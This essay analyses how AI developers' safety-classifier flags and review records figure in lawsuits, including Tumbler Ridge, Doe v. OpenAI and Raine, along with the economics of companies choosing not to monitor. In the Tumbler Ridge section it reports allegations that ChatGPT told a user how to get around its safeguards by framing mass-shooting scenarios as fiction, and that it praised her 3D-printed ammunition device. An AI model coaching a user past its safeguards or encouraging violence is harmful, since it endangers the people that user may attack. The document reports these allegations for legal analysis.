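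Reading every flag would be expensive, but a company could sort its queue by account and start with accounts that had 30 or more flags. Some of these would belong to people with legitimate reasons for the flagged conversations, such as novelists and nurses, but a reviewer could usually identify them in a few minutes. Google would have to explain why it hadn't done this review. It could answer that "sensitive" flags are so common on heavy users' accounts that having 38 isn't unusual. Checking that claim would require Google's own figures on how many accounts reach that number.

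### Tumbler Ridge: a flag that people reviewed

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who became the suspect in a mass shooting eight months later. According to one of the lawsuits, the flag's category was "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it banned the account for breaking its usage policies but did not refer her to the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

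On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. In April, families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. On 2 September another 30 people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. The province of British Columbia is also suing.

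These plaintiffs can point to people who read the conversations, so they don't have to infer what OpenAI knew from a score. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team reviewed what the system had flagged, concluded that it "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the recommendation. They name the team's head, Chris Lehane, who isn't a defendant.

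Bond reports that at least one of the complaints makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet support with direct knowledge. OpenAI denies the allegation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision, and said that political and public-relations considerations play no part in such decisions. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane.

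Kwon's denial is narrow. He takes for granted that OpenAI made a decision about referral, and his quoted remarks don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, The Wall Street Journal had reported that employees discussed whether to call the police and decided against it. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

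If the investigators' notes show that they judged the conversations to be violent fantasy, OpenAI can defend the outcome as an honest mistake by trained people with a difficult job. If the notes show that they judged the threat credible and someone senior overruled them, that would prove the company understood the danger and chose not to report it. It would also affect punitive damages. One September complaint alleges that Altman "ratified" the decision, a verb the lawyers probably chose because California's punitive damages statute uses it for a manager's approval of someone else's misconduct.

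Even if the notes were damning, the plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. They must show that a report to the police in June 2025, when the flag was raised, would have led the police to do something that prevented the shooting eight months later. The flag alone is not evidence of what the police would have done.

OpenAI can argue that it banned a dangerous user and had no way of knowing she had opened a second account. The plaintiffs can answer that someone banned for planning gun violence is likely to open another account, and that the ban protected OpenAI's service but not the people of Tumbler Ridge. Whether OpenAI should have recognised her is a question of constructive knowledge, and the answer may depend on details such as whether she used the same phone or a similar email address.

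Some of the evidence most damaging to OpenAI may be in ChatGPT's replies. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises reports by Mother Jones, an American magazine, that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction, and that it praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. If these reports are accurate, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product made the danger worse, not just that OpenAI failed to warn anyone. The reports would also help explain how a classifier that caught earlier conversations could have missed later ones.

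### Doe v. OpenAI: a flag that the company withdrew

Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families, sued OpenAI in April 2026 on behalf of a woman it calls Jane Doe. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Doe's former boyfriend, an entrepreneur, to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. He allegedly used the chatbot to write pseudo-clinical reports about Doe and sent such material to her family, friends and colleagues.

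Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI emailed him to say it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed at once. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision, and would consider no more appeals. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and was restoring it.

Doe has no direct access to his conversations. She knows about the flag because he had started copying her into his emails, including those to OpenAI. A safety record can therefore reach an opponent without discovery if the company tells the user about its decision. The emails give the category but not the messages that triggered it, the score or the reason for the reversal, which limits what they can prove. Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team restored the account, but the emails quoted in the complaint are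 signed by "the OpenAI team" and don't identify a reviewer.

The complaint's timeline is also unclear. Its introduction describes the reviewer examining an account that contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Doe's evidence for those titles is a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the review. A later passage treats the conversations as signs that he was getting worse after OpenAI had restored his access. They may have existed in August, but the screenshot doesn't show that they did, so it doesn't establish that the reviewer could have seen them.

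The reviewer may have been right that the flag was a false positive but failed to see that the man was dangerous. The man's files included large amounts of text about breathing, asphyxiation and foetal oxygen, and a classifier for mass-casualty weapons might well mistake some of that for chemical weapons research. A reviewer who only had to decide whether he was building such a weapon could reasonably have said no. Doe alleges that he was a danger to her in particular, and a flag for mass-casualty weapons is poor evidence that the company knew he was stalking her.

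Her other evidence supports her claim better. Days after OpenAI restored the account, the man sent its Trust and Safety team a link to one of his reports, which gave Doe's full name. On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was carefully reviewing the information. She alleges she heard nothing more. The man's threats grew worse, and police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

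OpenAI's emails may matter more as evidence than its classifier scores. In Doe 1 v. Twitter, the appeals court treated Twitter's statement that it had reviewed the content as evidence of actual knowledge. OpenAI made a very similar statement when it rejected the man's appeal, and again when it answered Doe. The Twitter ruling concerned a different statute, so it doesn't bind the court here. But it suggests that a stock phrase in a customer-service email can be stronger evidence than the score that led to it, because the company is stating that someone reviewed the content.

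The flag does support Doe's claim for negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for handing a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is unfit to have it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Doe argues that OpenAI took its product away from a man it considered dangerous and then gave it back. This claim doesn't require a duty to warn strangers, because it concerns OpenAI's own decision to serve him. But the court must accept that access to a chatbot is comparable to the keys of a car, and no other part of the record will help her show that.

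### How OpenAI uses the same records in its defence

OpenAI has used its logs to argue that its safeguards worked. In a filing of 25 November 2025 in the Raine case, it denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and cited more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot urged him to seek help. It also blamed misuse of the product and Adam's existing risk factors, and relied on Section 230. Particle News' *openai disputes liability in teen suicide case* reports that OpenAI gave the court full transcripts under seal. Google has likewise said that Gemini repeatedly referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline.

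In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively from her conversations.

OpenAI also used the logs to answer the allegation that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 had made it easier for her to obtain violent content. OpenAI says that after a series of cautious replies from ChatGPT, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools instead. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, IT之家 reports. If a jury accepts this account, it weakens the claim that ChatGPT contributed much to the attack.

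These records help OpenAI's defence in several ways. Frequent refusals and referrals suggest that it took reasonable care and so may not have breached any duty. They also make it harder to show the conscious disregard that punitive damages require. They help OpenAI dispute causation too, since a user who ignored 100 suggestions to get help might have ignored any other warning. OpenAI could make none of these arguments without the conversations or some record of how ChatGPT responded.

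But a count of refusals is hard to interpret without the number of requests. For example, 1,800 refusals would mean that ChatGPT refused 90% of Van Rootselaar's violent prompts if she sent 2,000, but only 9% if she sent 20,000. Even a high percentage might not be reassuring, because one detailed answer about weapons could do more harm than hundreds of refusals prevented. In the Raine case, the parents' figures allow a rough comparison. If ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help 120 times, each time in response to a different flagged message, more than 250 flagged messages would still have received no such suggestion.

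The larger difficulty for OpenAI is that the 1,800 refusals show not only that its system responded to Van Rootselaar, but also that it detected something unacceptable in what she wrote each time. A model can refuse a request without any classifier sending the conversation to a reviewer, but the plaintiffs will want to know why so many refusals didn't lead a person to look. The question is most serious for the second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know she had. If several hundred of the refusals happened there, its systems were refusing a banned user's violent requests for months while its staff remained unaware of her.

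Adam Raine's parents can make a similar reply. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which is compatible with the parents' allegation that it never ended a conversation with him. A jury might decide that 100 suggestions show persistence, or that the company should have tried something else after the first 20 failed.

### Where the cases stand

One of the few court decisions so far concerns public access to the records. OpenAI asked to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations under seal, so that the parties and the judge could read them but the public could not. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in northern California denied the request. According to The Canadian Press, she found that OpenAI had not shown specific and compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access to court records, and that a blanket request was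 "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed many of the conversations.

OpenAI had given three reasons for secrecy, and Corley rejected each. It cited privacy, but in more than a month no person or institution in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. It cited the police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy and the provincial government opposed it. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when providers may disclose their users' communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI couldn't itself consent to the disclosure.

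The last point may affect other cases, because if the Act did cover chatbots, AI companies could cite it to resist handing over users' conversations in civil lawsuits. Corley ruled only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers them, so another company could still make a better argument. She kept the passages about weapons and explosives under seal and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for submitting them. She declined to redact material that the plaintiffs considered sexual, because how ChatGPT responded to a troubled user who had identified herself as a minor is a central issue in the case.

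The more important decision, on whether to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, is still to come. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September 2026. A less redacted version of its argument became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies that it has the duty to warn, known from Tarasoff, that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person".

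Because the judge must take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at this stage, OpenAI needs an argument that succeeds even if its investigators read the conversations, found the threat credible and recommended calling the police. If the court agrees that there was no duty, the review record will still prove what OpenAI knew, but that knowledge won't make it liable for failing to warn. The reference to an identifiable person also gives OpenAI a fallback. Even if the court extends the therapist's duty to AI companies, OpenAI can argue that Van Rootselaar named no victim. The plaintiffs seem to be trying to meet this objection by alleging a threat against "real people", but those people may not have been identifiable.

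The aiding and abetting claim generally requires the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. It doesn't depend on a duty to warn. The June review is useful evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time, but the plaintiffs also need evidence that OpenAI knew what its product was helping Van Rootselaar do in the months that followed, when she was using the second account. Nothing in the public record so far indicates that any employee knew this.

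OpenAI makes a stronger claim of ignorance in a federal lawsuit in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It can hardly claim such ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, where it had banned the user. If the case continues, the plaintiff has a strong reason to request the classifier scores on the gunman's account, because even a flag that no one read would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting.

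In another case, a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed without deciding what OpenAI knew. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate, partly because his family had filed a separate suit in state court for his mother's estate. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The dispute was over whether the family could sue in both federal and state court, and had little to do with what OpenAI's systems recorded.

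State governments have also sued, but flags play a small part in their cases so far. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) of 1 June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight more lawsuits. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they weren't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they rely largely on whistleblowers and other internal critics to show that OpenAI should have known better. They also cite the company's public admissions about AI agents that misbehaved.

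A single user's flags prove little about whether an advertisement was false. Totals across all users would be more useful to the states. If OpenAI's classifiers were flagging thousands of teenagers' conversations for self-harm in the same month that the company assured parents ChatGPT was safe for them, those totals would support a claim of deception. The states could request them in discovery.

No court appears to have ruled yet that a stored flag amounts to actual knowledge when no person has read the flagged conversation. The closest ruling is the October 2025 order in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. The judge provisionally accepted that guardrail records could show actual knowledge, but the publishers dropped that claim before anyone tested it. The Tumbler Ridge case may not settle the question, because people did read the flagged conversations. Raine and Gavalas are more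 likely to settle it, although the plaintiffs in both could win by showing only that a careful company would have looked.

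## Is a developer better off not looking?

Google would face no claim over 38 unread flags if it had never run the system that raised them. A cautious lawyer reading the Gavalas complaint might therefore advise other AI companies to monitor less. Whether that is good advice depends mainly on how courts treat a company that didn't know about a danger and how often the company could have done something about it.

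### What economists say about staying ignorant

Shavell (1992) analysed a general version of this question in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. He considered someone whose activity might hurt other people, but who doesn't yet know how much damage an accident would do. This person can find out before deciding how much care to take, has no insurance, and cares only about average costs.

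*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the results on how liability rules affect an injurer's incentive to learn about risk. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm however careful they were, so they learn as much as they should and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, they pay only if they were careless, and the result depends on how the court defines carelessness.

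An invented example shows why the definition matters. A company launches a chatbot feature that has a 25% chance of being dangerous. An accident would cause $20 million of harm if the feature is dangerous and $2 million if it isn't. The chance of an accident is 20%, or 5% if the company spends $1 million on a precaution.

The precaution is worth buying for a dangerous feature, where it cuts the expected harm from $4 million to $1 million, but not for a safe one, where it saves only $300,000. A company that doesn't know which kind of feature it has would do slightly better without the precaution. Finding out therefore saves society $500,000 on average, before the cost of the investigation. The table shows what the company itself would pay.

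| Legal rule | Expected cost if ignorant | Expected cost if informed | Value of learning to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.3 million | $0.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Negligence, judged by the danger the company knew about | $0 | $0.25 million | minus $0.25 million |
| Negligence, judged by the actual danger | $1 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million |

Under strict liability, the company gains exactly what society gains from investigating. If the court judges the company by what it knew, ignorance is a complete defence, because skipping the precaution was reasonable given the information it had. An informed company would have to take the precaution one time in four, so this company is better off refusing the information even if it is free. If the court judges by the actual danger, the company has too much reason to investigate, because a company that meets the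 standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Kaplow and Shavell reached a similar conclusion in a related paper.

A court can also ask whether a reasonable company would have investigated. In the example, it could find the company negligent for not investigating if doing so would have cost less than $500,000. A federal appeals court used this kind of reasoning in The T.J. Hooper (1932), after two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

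Injurers who can buy insurance may prefer not to know whether their activity is dangerous, even under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that the injurer dislikes risk and can buy cover at a fair price. An injurer who doesn't know whether the activity is dangerous can buy a policy at the average price, which also protects them from a higher price if it turns out to be dangerous. An injurer who finds out first pays more if the activity is dangerous and less if it is safe. This matters less for a large company, whose shareholders can spread their risks, than for an individual.

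For AI, the more immediate problem may be that insurers aren't asking about safeguards. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent coverage" under existing policies that don't price the risk. A company with good monitoring therefore pays for it but gets no discount. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask and to set prices accordingly, which would give companies a reason to monitor that doesn't depend on the courts.

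Customers can also punish a company for what it learns. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that makes companies reveal what they know about their products' risks with one that lets them keep quiet. In the model, each company makes a different product and doesn't initially know how much harm its product will cause, but can pay to find out, at a cost that varies between companies. Customers can't tell whether a silent company is ignorant or hiding something, so they trust it somewhat less than a company they know to be ignorant, but more than one that has admitted bad news.

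Suppose a company earns $9 million if customers learn that its product is safe, $3 million if they learn that it is dangerous, and $5 million if they know that nobody has checked. Safe and dangerous are equally likely. If the company must reveal the result, checking brings in $6 million on average, which is $1 million more than not checking. If the company may hide a bad result, and silent companies earn $4.5 million, checking brings in $6.75 million on average, which is $2.25 million more than staying ignorant and silent. A company that would have to spend $2 million on the check will do it only if it can bury bad news. (These figures are invented too.)

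The advantage of forced disclosure is that customers see any bad news companies have. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. They get essentially the same result when companies are liable for negligence, because in the model every company takes enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability the choice of rule makes no difference, because customers receive full compensation for any harm and so don't need to know the risk.

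Discovery resembles forced disclosure because a company must hand over bad records along with good ones, but it happens only if someone sues, and the first reader is an opponent rather than a customer. The main result probably still applies, so a company that expects to reveal whatever it finds has less reason to search. It may have enough reason anyway, since checking in the example was worth $1 million even when the company had to reveal the result.

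### When does recording a case pay?

Neither model includes what probably worries an AI company's lawyers most, which is a record of a particular dangerous user that the company failed to act on. A small illustrative model can add it. It compares recording a case with not monitoring at all:

gain from recording = p[W + aV − (1 − a)K] − r

- p is the chance that the case is real.
- a is the chance that the company acts in time on a real case it has recorded.
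- V is the loss the company avoids by acting.
- K is the added liability if it recorded a real case and left it unanswered.
- W is the added liability for not monitoring.
- r is the cost of recording and reviewing the case.

If the case is real, recording it spares the company W. With probability a, the company also acts in time and avoids V. Otherwise the harm happens, and the company pays K because the plaintiff can now show the jury a flag.

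Suppose V is $10 million, K is $2 million and W is zero. Recording loses money if a is below 1/6, because the expected penalty for unanswered flags exceeds the expected savings. At a = 0.1, for example, each real case the company records saves it $1 million on average through the flags it acts on and costs it $1.8 million on average through those it leaves unanswered, for a net loss of $800,000.

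Buying a more accurate classifier doesn't directly solve the company's problem. Precision, *p*, multiplies the whole bracket, so raising it doesn't change whether the bracket is positive. Higher precision helps only indirectly, by giving reviewers fewer false alarms to read, which raises *a*.

Review capacity has a more direct effect. Suppose the company prevents the harm in half of the real cases that a reviewer opens in time. It must then review more than a third of its flags to get *a* above one in six. In the earlier example of a million conversations, reading a third of the flags would take about 280 hours. A company with 300 hours of staff time would be better off recording everything, while one with 200 hours would be better off recording nothing, unless it could store only the flags it had time to read.

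The extra 100 hours might cost a few thousand dollars, far less than the other figures. On these assumptions, the model is mainly an argument against half-hearted monitoring. A company that runs a classifier but understaffs its review team gets the worst result, which it can fix by hiring reviewers or switching the classifier off. Switching it off becomes more attractive if reviewers can do little even when they recognise the danger, perhaps because the user has already opened an account elsewhere.

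A duty to monitor makes switching off more expensive. If W is $1 million, the bracket at a = 0.1 rises from minus $800,000 to plus $200,000. The company must still cover r, but with the 0.9% precision of the earlier example, $200,000 per real case is worth about $1,800 per flag, which easily pays for five minutes of reading. Ignoring r, the smallest a at which recording pays is:

a = (K − W) / (V + K)

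With W at $1 million, that is one in twelve. With W at $2 million, it is zero, because a company that didn't look faces as much added liability as one that looked and did nothing. The law therefore doesn't need a very heavy penalty for failing to monitor. In this example, a W of one-tenth of V is enough to make monitoring worthwhile for a company that acts on only one real case in ten.

Much also depends on V, the company's loss rather than the victim's. If the law holds a company liable only when it knew about the danger, a company with no records would pay little even after a terrible attack, so it would save little by preventing one. If V is only $1 million and K is still $2 million, recording saves the company money only if a is above two-thirds. Lior warns that a broad duty to act could discourage monitoring, but Lior's narrower duty, limited to reviewed flags, could do so too.

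The federal statute on child sexual abuse material also punishes only companies that know about the material, yet Google and many others scan for it voluntarily. Reputation is presumably one reason. Another is that the statute requires only a report, which a company can file every time, so a is close to one and K hardly matters. Recorded knowledge is much riskier for a company if the law then requires it to prevent a shooting.

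The model leaves out some factors that favour recording. For example, logs can also help the defence, as in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, which lowers the effective K. The model also leaves out at least one factor that favours ignorance. K is probably higher once a person has read the flag, so a company that reviews a case and does nothing may be worse off than one that never opened it. Nobody outside the companies knows the real values, but W may be close to zero in many places because wilful blindness is hard to prove.

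### What companies write down after a data breach

Companies that suffer cyberattacks face a similar choice. After an attack, a company usually brings in forensic investigators to work out how the intruders got in. The findings help it repair its network, but they would also help customers sue it for poor security. The company's lawyers therefore often hire the investigators themselves, hoping that privilege will keep the findings out of discovery.

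*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Many of the lawyers blamed recent rulings that had denied privilege to such reports, including one against the bank Capital One in 2020. One lawyer said written reports had fallen from about 75% of cases before that ruling to less than 25% after it.

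The lawyers' reasoning is close to what K represents in the model. One lawyer described an investigator who suggests nine improvements. The client makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack. The list then becomes evidence of negligence, so this lawyer kept such suggestions out of reports.

Investigators described the problems with giving advice orally instead of in a written report. Employees who heard the advice leave, and a list of 7,000 internet addresses is too long to read over the phone. IT directors lose a document that could have helped them get a bigger budget. Lawyers are also more willing to commission a report if the company's security was good, so the written record tends to omit the incidents from which the company could learn most.

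Legal exposure clearly led these companies to write less down, but it doesn't seem to have made them investigate less. Schwarcz and colleagues also asked about work done before any breach, such as hiring testers to break into a network. Courts rarely treat this work as privileged. For instance, a court rejected the health insurer Premera's privilege claim over two years of technology audits. Lawyers reacted by toning reports down. One lawyer, alarmed by an assessment full of red warnings, told the testers to leave it as a draft.

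Even so, most of those asked thought the risk of companies skipping such work was "more theoretical rather than real", because preventing an attack was worth far more to the company than keeping a bad report out of a later lawsuit. In the model's terms, V was much larger than K. But some lawyers thought the lack of privilege might deter clients.

Running a safety classifier is more like testing a network than investigating a breach, because it can still prevent the harm, and that is a reason to expect AI companies to keep monitoring. One of the lawyers gave as a reason for not worrying that a company was very unlikely to suffer an attack whose cause an earlier assessment had identified. That reason applies poorly to chatbots, because a classifier can score every message. If a user discusses an attack at length and then carries it out, the classifier probably flagged the conversation.

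Lawyers can ask a human investigator to report by phone or to use neutral wording in a written report, but an AI company that wants a less damaging written record from a classifier has to change the software or delete its output.

The study's interviews can show how people reason, but not how common a practice is. They didn't include companies' own general counsels, who would be more likely to know about tests that a company decided not to run. Some interviewees earn money from pre-breach work, which gives them a reason to call it worthwhile.

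Insurers may be able to counter this incentive. The interviews showed that lawyers often refuse to give insurers anything in writing about a breach. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. A company that needed the report to get paid would lose money if it didn't provide one.

### Meta's research on teenagers

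In the data-breach cases, companies investigated but avoided writing down the results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is accused of interfering with its researchers' studies of how its apps affect users, including teenagers. In October 2021, after some of their findings leaked, Meta's president of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then hides what it dislikes.

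The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law. The documents Meta handed over in discovery included four in which researchers discussed advice from Meta's lawyers. The District's lawyers pointed out that these might be privileged, and Meta demanded them back. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected the demand on 23 October 2025 in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

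According to her order, two of the documents relay advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. A third discusses the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerns a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. All four date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced many lawsuits on the same subject.

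Williams assumed that the documents were privileged but applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege if a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, under the case law she relied on, other serious misconduct. She found only probable cause to believe that Meta had done this, and she noted in a footnote that the court was not deciding whether it had.

Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. This doesn't answer the whole allegation, because if a lawyer stops a study before it starts, there are no findings to delete.

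Other judges have not settled the matter. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against Meta, reports that Williams refused to reconsider her decision. On 16 July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had supported Meta's request. That test is hard to meet, so the court's refusal doesn't necessarily mean it agreed with her.

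In California, the federal judge overseeing discovery in the wider litigation has said that the exception doesn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). These are probably the same four documents, since the order's title refers to "Four Meta Documents".

That title appears in the list of authorities in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, along with "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", a 2023 article from an association of corporate lawyers. Advice to be careful about what one writes is evidently routine. The judges seem to disagree about when such advice becomes misconduct.

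Jurors in two 2026 trials saw internal company documents about young users. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in total. The jurors also heard much other evidence, including the results of New Mexico's investigation with decoy accounts, so the verdicts don't show what would have happened if Meta had never done the research.

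A company lawyer could still conclude that Meta would have been safer without the research. But the attempt to limit it created more evidence, because the researchers wrote to each other about what the lawyers had told them. A company that starts looking and then stops can therefore increase its own W, because the plaintiff can show that it chose to be ignorant, which is harder to show about a company that never looked. The four documents don't show how much research Meta gave up.

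### Apple's abandoned photo scanning

In August 2021, Apple announced a system it had built to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people store on iCloud, but it then decided not to use it. Before uploading a photo, the user's phone would compare the photo's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Apple's staff would examine an account only after about 30 matches, and the company put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

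Privacy and security researchers objected to the plan, and Apple paused it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Apple later explained that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to scan for other material. Nothing public suggests that Apple worried about what the matches would prove in court. It had little reason to, because nearly every flagged account would have been a real case and Apple could have met its legal duty by filing a report.

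The decision led to lawsuits anyway. In December 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse is shown in images that still circulate sued Apple in a federal court in California. Her lawyers identified a potential class of 2,680 victims and sought more than $1.2 billion. West Virginia's attorney general filed a separate suit in February 2026. The plaintiffs argue that Apple had a workable design for detecting such images and chose not to use it. They can point out that Apple sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children 267 reports in 2023, while Google sent about 1.5 million.

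The $450,000 is a demand, not an award, so it isn't a good estimate of W. The plaintiffs have a harder legal argument to make than the young men who sued Twitter, because the claims against Apple are largely about its failure to search. Current American law therefore seems to be more lenient toward a company that didn't look than toward one that looked and failed to report. But even a weak claim is expensive to defend against, and Apple's public announcement made this one easier to bring.

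Not scanning also didn't protect Apple from evidence of what it knew in general. In 2020 one of its anti-fraud managers messaged a colleague that Apple was the greatest platform for distributing abuse images. The message emerged in an unrelated lawsuit by the games company Epic, and people suing Apple over such images now quote it. It doesn't show that Apple knew about any particular photo, but a claim about a product's design may not require proof of that.

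Apple still checks for some content without keeping its own record of the results. Its Communication Safety feature detects on the phone when a child is about to view or send a nude image, then blurs the image and warns the child. Apple receives no report, so it has nothing to produce in discovery. This works for an on-screen warning, but no one at Apple can follow up on a serious case.

### What changes if the law requires records?

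A legislature could remove the advantage of ignorance by requiring every developer to keep the records. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue for this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and call its result the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

The law makes developers document their risks, their safeguards and what they find after release. Regulators can read the documents in full, the public can read a redacted version, and courts can compare one developer's documents with another's. A developer with poor practices can no longer protect itself by keeping no records, so the best way to have a good record is to follow good practices.

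Casper and colleagues argue that without such a requirement, companies have a perverse incentive to suppress evidence of danger. They quote a 2016 legal guide that warns companies about engineers who report a design problem to a supervisor by email. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 decision about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. These sources are evidence that lawyers warn companies about such emails and that internal documents can hurt a company, but they don't measure how often companies act on the warnings.

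The crash tests in the Ford case were damaging mainly because they had revealed the problem and managers had declined to make cheap changes. In the model, K applies only to a danger that the company recorded and didn't act on, so Ford could have avoided K by fixing the tank.

Polinsky and Shavell found that forced disclosure makes companies learn less when they are free to decide whether to investigate. They add that if a government could perfectly regulate the search for information, it should require disclosure as well. Their result seems to contradict the 7D effect, but Casper and colleagues want the law to require much of the search, including risk assessments and monitoring reports. Whether regulators know enough to specify a good search remains in dispute.

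Polinsky and Shavell doubt that rules requiring companies to test their products would make them test enough. For example, American rules require manufacturers to test a bicycle's brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. An AI company could likewise comply with a vague monitoring rule by running a classifier that covers few categories and rarely flags anything. Comparing developers' records in court might expose this, unless they all did the same.

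When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union fully required reports on post-release monitoring, and none of the seven gave courts the power to compare developers' documents.

California has since created a narrow duty of this kind. Since January 2026, companies that operate companion chatbots there have had to have a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue, so W is now above zero for these companies. But a company can easily report its total referrals without monitoring well, and one with a weak classifier would report a lower number.

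### Has any AI developer cut its monitoring for legal reasons?

No AI developer is publicly known to have limited its monitoring for fear of lawsuits. The closest example is the allegation in Raine that OpenAI chose not to send suicide and self-harm flags to human reviewers. Even if it did, no public evidence links that choice to a fear of lawsuits. Privacy is at least as plausible a reason, since many people would hate to have a stranger read such conversations.

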